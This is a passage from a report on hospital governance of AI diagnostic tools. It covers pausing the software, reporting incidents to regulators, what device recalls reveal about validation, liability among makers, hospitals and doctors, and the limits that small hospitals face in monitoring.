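Pausing the tool also carries risks. Staff who are used to it may take an unmarked scan as reassuring when the software is off, so the screen should show that it is off, and the lead radiologist should tell every shift. A hospital that has let software replace one of two readers needs a second reader available before it can pause the software safely. Rehearsing a pause once a year is worthwhile, and it also lets the department measure how well people work without the tool.

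### Reporting an incident

US hospitals must report to both the FDA and the manufacturer, within ten working days, any death that a device may have caused or contributed to. They must report serious injuries to the manufacturer, or to the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown. Reporting a malfunction that hurt nobody is voluntary for hospitals. The Joint Commission and Coalition for Health AI recommend recording AI failures in the hospital's ordinary incident system and sending details, without names, to an independent safety organisation. ECRI, a patient safety organisation, now accepts reports of AI-related risks from healthcare providers (Taylor, 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors*).

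In the UK, the Royal College of Radiologists tells departments to report adverse incidents to the MHRA themselves, whether or not the manufacturer does. Its definition of an adverse incident includes near misses and anything that affected a patient's diagnosis or treatment, so a missed case can qualify even if the software worked as designed.

A useful report contains the software version, the threshold, the score, the time of the alarm or a note that there was none, the scanner model and what staff did. Staff should save these details the same day, because a later update may make the result impossible to reproduce. In its *AHA Letter to FDA on AI-enabled Medical Devices* (2025), the American Hospital Association complains that the FDA's reporting system sorts events only into malfunctions, injuries and deaths. The association wants extra fields for unstable algorithms and for differences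 between the training data and the hospital's patients.

### What recalls suggest about validation

A recall is a maker's correction or removal of a faulty product, and for software it is often a patch. Branden Lee, Tinglong Dai and colleagues examined 950 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by November 2024 (*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, 2025). Sixty of them had been recalled, 182 times in total, most often for errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation, and most of the recalled devices had never been through a clinical trial. *Benefit-Risk Reporting*, which covered fewer devices, reports 113 recalls of 40 products, mainly for software problems.

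The early timing of the recalls is consistent with makers finding faults in hospitals that they should have found in testing. The link between recalls and missing trials is less certain, because most devices that were never recalled had no trial either. Publicly traded companies made about half of the devices but accounted for more than 90% of the recalls. Investors may have pushed these companies to launch early, or the companies may have more customers to notice faults and larger departments to handle recalls. A maker that never looks for problems will have a clean record, so a buyer should ask what the maker has found and fixed, and be wary if it has found nothing.

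### Who answers for an error

Doctors, hospitals and makers disagree about who should be responsible when a tool is wrong. The debate intensified after the FDA asked for views on generative AI devices in August 2026. The agency received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*. Vaidya (2026) reports in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* that provider groups want technology companies to be responsible for the devices' safety and performance because the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. The telehealth lobby ATA Action also called for manufacturer accountability, according to Pennic (2026) in *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*.

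For AI devices in general, the American Hospital Association argues that vendors must answer for the continuing integrity of their products, since hospitals can't see inside the models and so struggle to find their flaws. It wants standards that set performance measures for vendors, the results that should trigger an investigation, and what vendors must tell users. It also asked the FDA not to apply such standards to decision-support software that falls outside device law, which would leave hospitals to monitor that software on their own.

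Business groups have put more weight on the drawbacks of regulation. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, whose members include both device makers and health systems, warns in *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026) that badly calibrated rules could delay useful tools and discourage investment. It wants requirements to rise gradually with risk and industry to help write evaluation standards. AdvaMed (2026), the device makers' trade body, asked the federal health IT office for regulatory reforms to speed up adoption.

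Makers control only part of how a model performs in use. The hospital chooses the patients, the scanners, how many nurses answer the alarms and often the threshold, and the maker may never learn what happened to a patient. Epic argued similarly when it blamed the Michigan results on the configuration. But the maker can compare results from hundreds of hospitals, and only the maker can repair the model.

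The FDA can require makers to monitor their products, but courts mostly decide who compensates an injured patient. Patients in the United States can sue a doctor or hospital for negligence and a maker for a defective product. Full premarket approval blocks many state-law claims against makers, but clearance based on similarity to an existing device, the route for nearly all AI devices, generally does not. In the European Union, a new product liability directive expressly covers software and applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It lets courts order makers to disclose evidence, and presume a defect in some cases that are too technical for a patient to prove.

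A reasonable starting point is to place responsibility on whoever could most easily have prevented the error.

| What went wrong | Main responsibility |
|---|---|
| The tool misses far more cases than stated, in patients it was made for | Maker |
| An update changes the scores and nobody warned the hospital | Maker |
| The hospital runs an adult tool on children | Hospital |
| A scanner upgrade triples the alarms and nobody retests | Hospital, shared with the maker if it knew of the problem from other sites |
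| A doctor dismisses an alarm despite clear signs of illness | Doctor |
| A nurse misses a true alarm among 200 false ones | Hospital |

Contracts can undo this division of responsibility, so a hospital should refuse terms that make it pay for faults in the model. It should also insist on access to the logs, because it could not prove such a fault without them. The division also doesn't cover harm that is nobody's fault, such as when a tool with a stated sensitivity of 70% misses a patient even though everyone did their job. Hospitals accept such harm with ordinary tests, but they should not tell patients that the software is safer than it is.

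### The cost for small hospitals

Rural hospitals and those serving poor communities may lack the staff for committees and monitoring, and many have therefore not adopted AI tools, according to the American Hospital Association. It suggests training, technical help and possibly grants. Joint Commission leaders say that their certification is meant to work for small rural clinics as well as large systems, as Olsen (2026) reports in *Can certification help solve healthcare’s AI governance gap?*

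Funding would solve only part of the problem, because a single hospital may see too few cases to measure sensitivity precisely. At 1% prevalence, a hospital that takes 20 head scans a day would see about 73 patients with the condition a year, and about 18 in 13 weeks. With 18 cases, its estimate of a 70% sensitivity would have a margin of error of 21 percentage points. A full year's data would still leave a margin of more than 10, so the hospital could not reliably detect a fall from 70% to 60% within a year, however much effort it put into monitoring.

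Small hospitals therefore need to pool their results with others that use the same version of the same tool. In the UK, the Royal College's AI registry can help departments find others using the same tool. In the United States, Stanford HAI suggests that policymakers could require vendors to monitor their tools as a condition of deployment, and that an independent body may be needed to oversee this because vendors are reluctant to reveal how their models work. Pooled figures can hide a fault at one site, such as an old scanner, so each hospital should still count its own alarms and unprocessed scans. With tool B, 20 scans a day would produce about five alarms a week, which would take less than an hour to review at ten minutes each. The contract, the checks after each update and the staff training take about as long for 20 scans a day as for 400.

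ATA Action argues that regulators should compare a device with the care a patient would get without it, which in some rural areas means months of waiting or no care at all. The argument is strong for a tool that adds a warning where no specialist is available. If nobody at a hospital would otherwise read a head scan until morning, a detector that catches 70% of bleeds overnight could help many patients despite its false alarms. But that hospital is also the most likely to treat an unmarked scan as normal, because it has nobody to check. It could use the detector to decide whom to transfer or which scans to send to a remote radiologist first, and still have every unmarked scan read in the morning.
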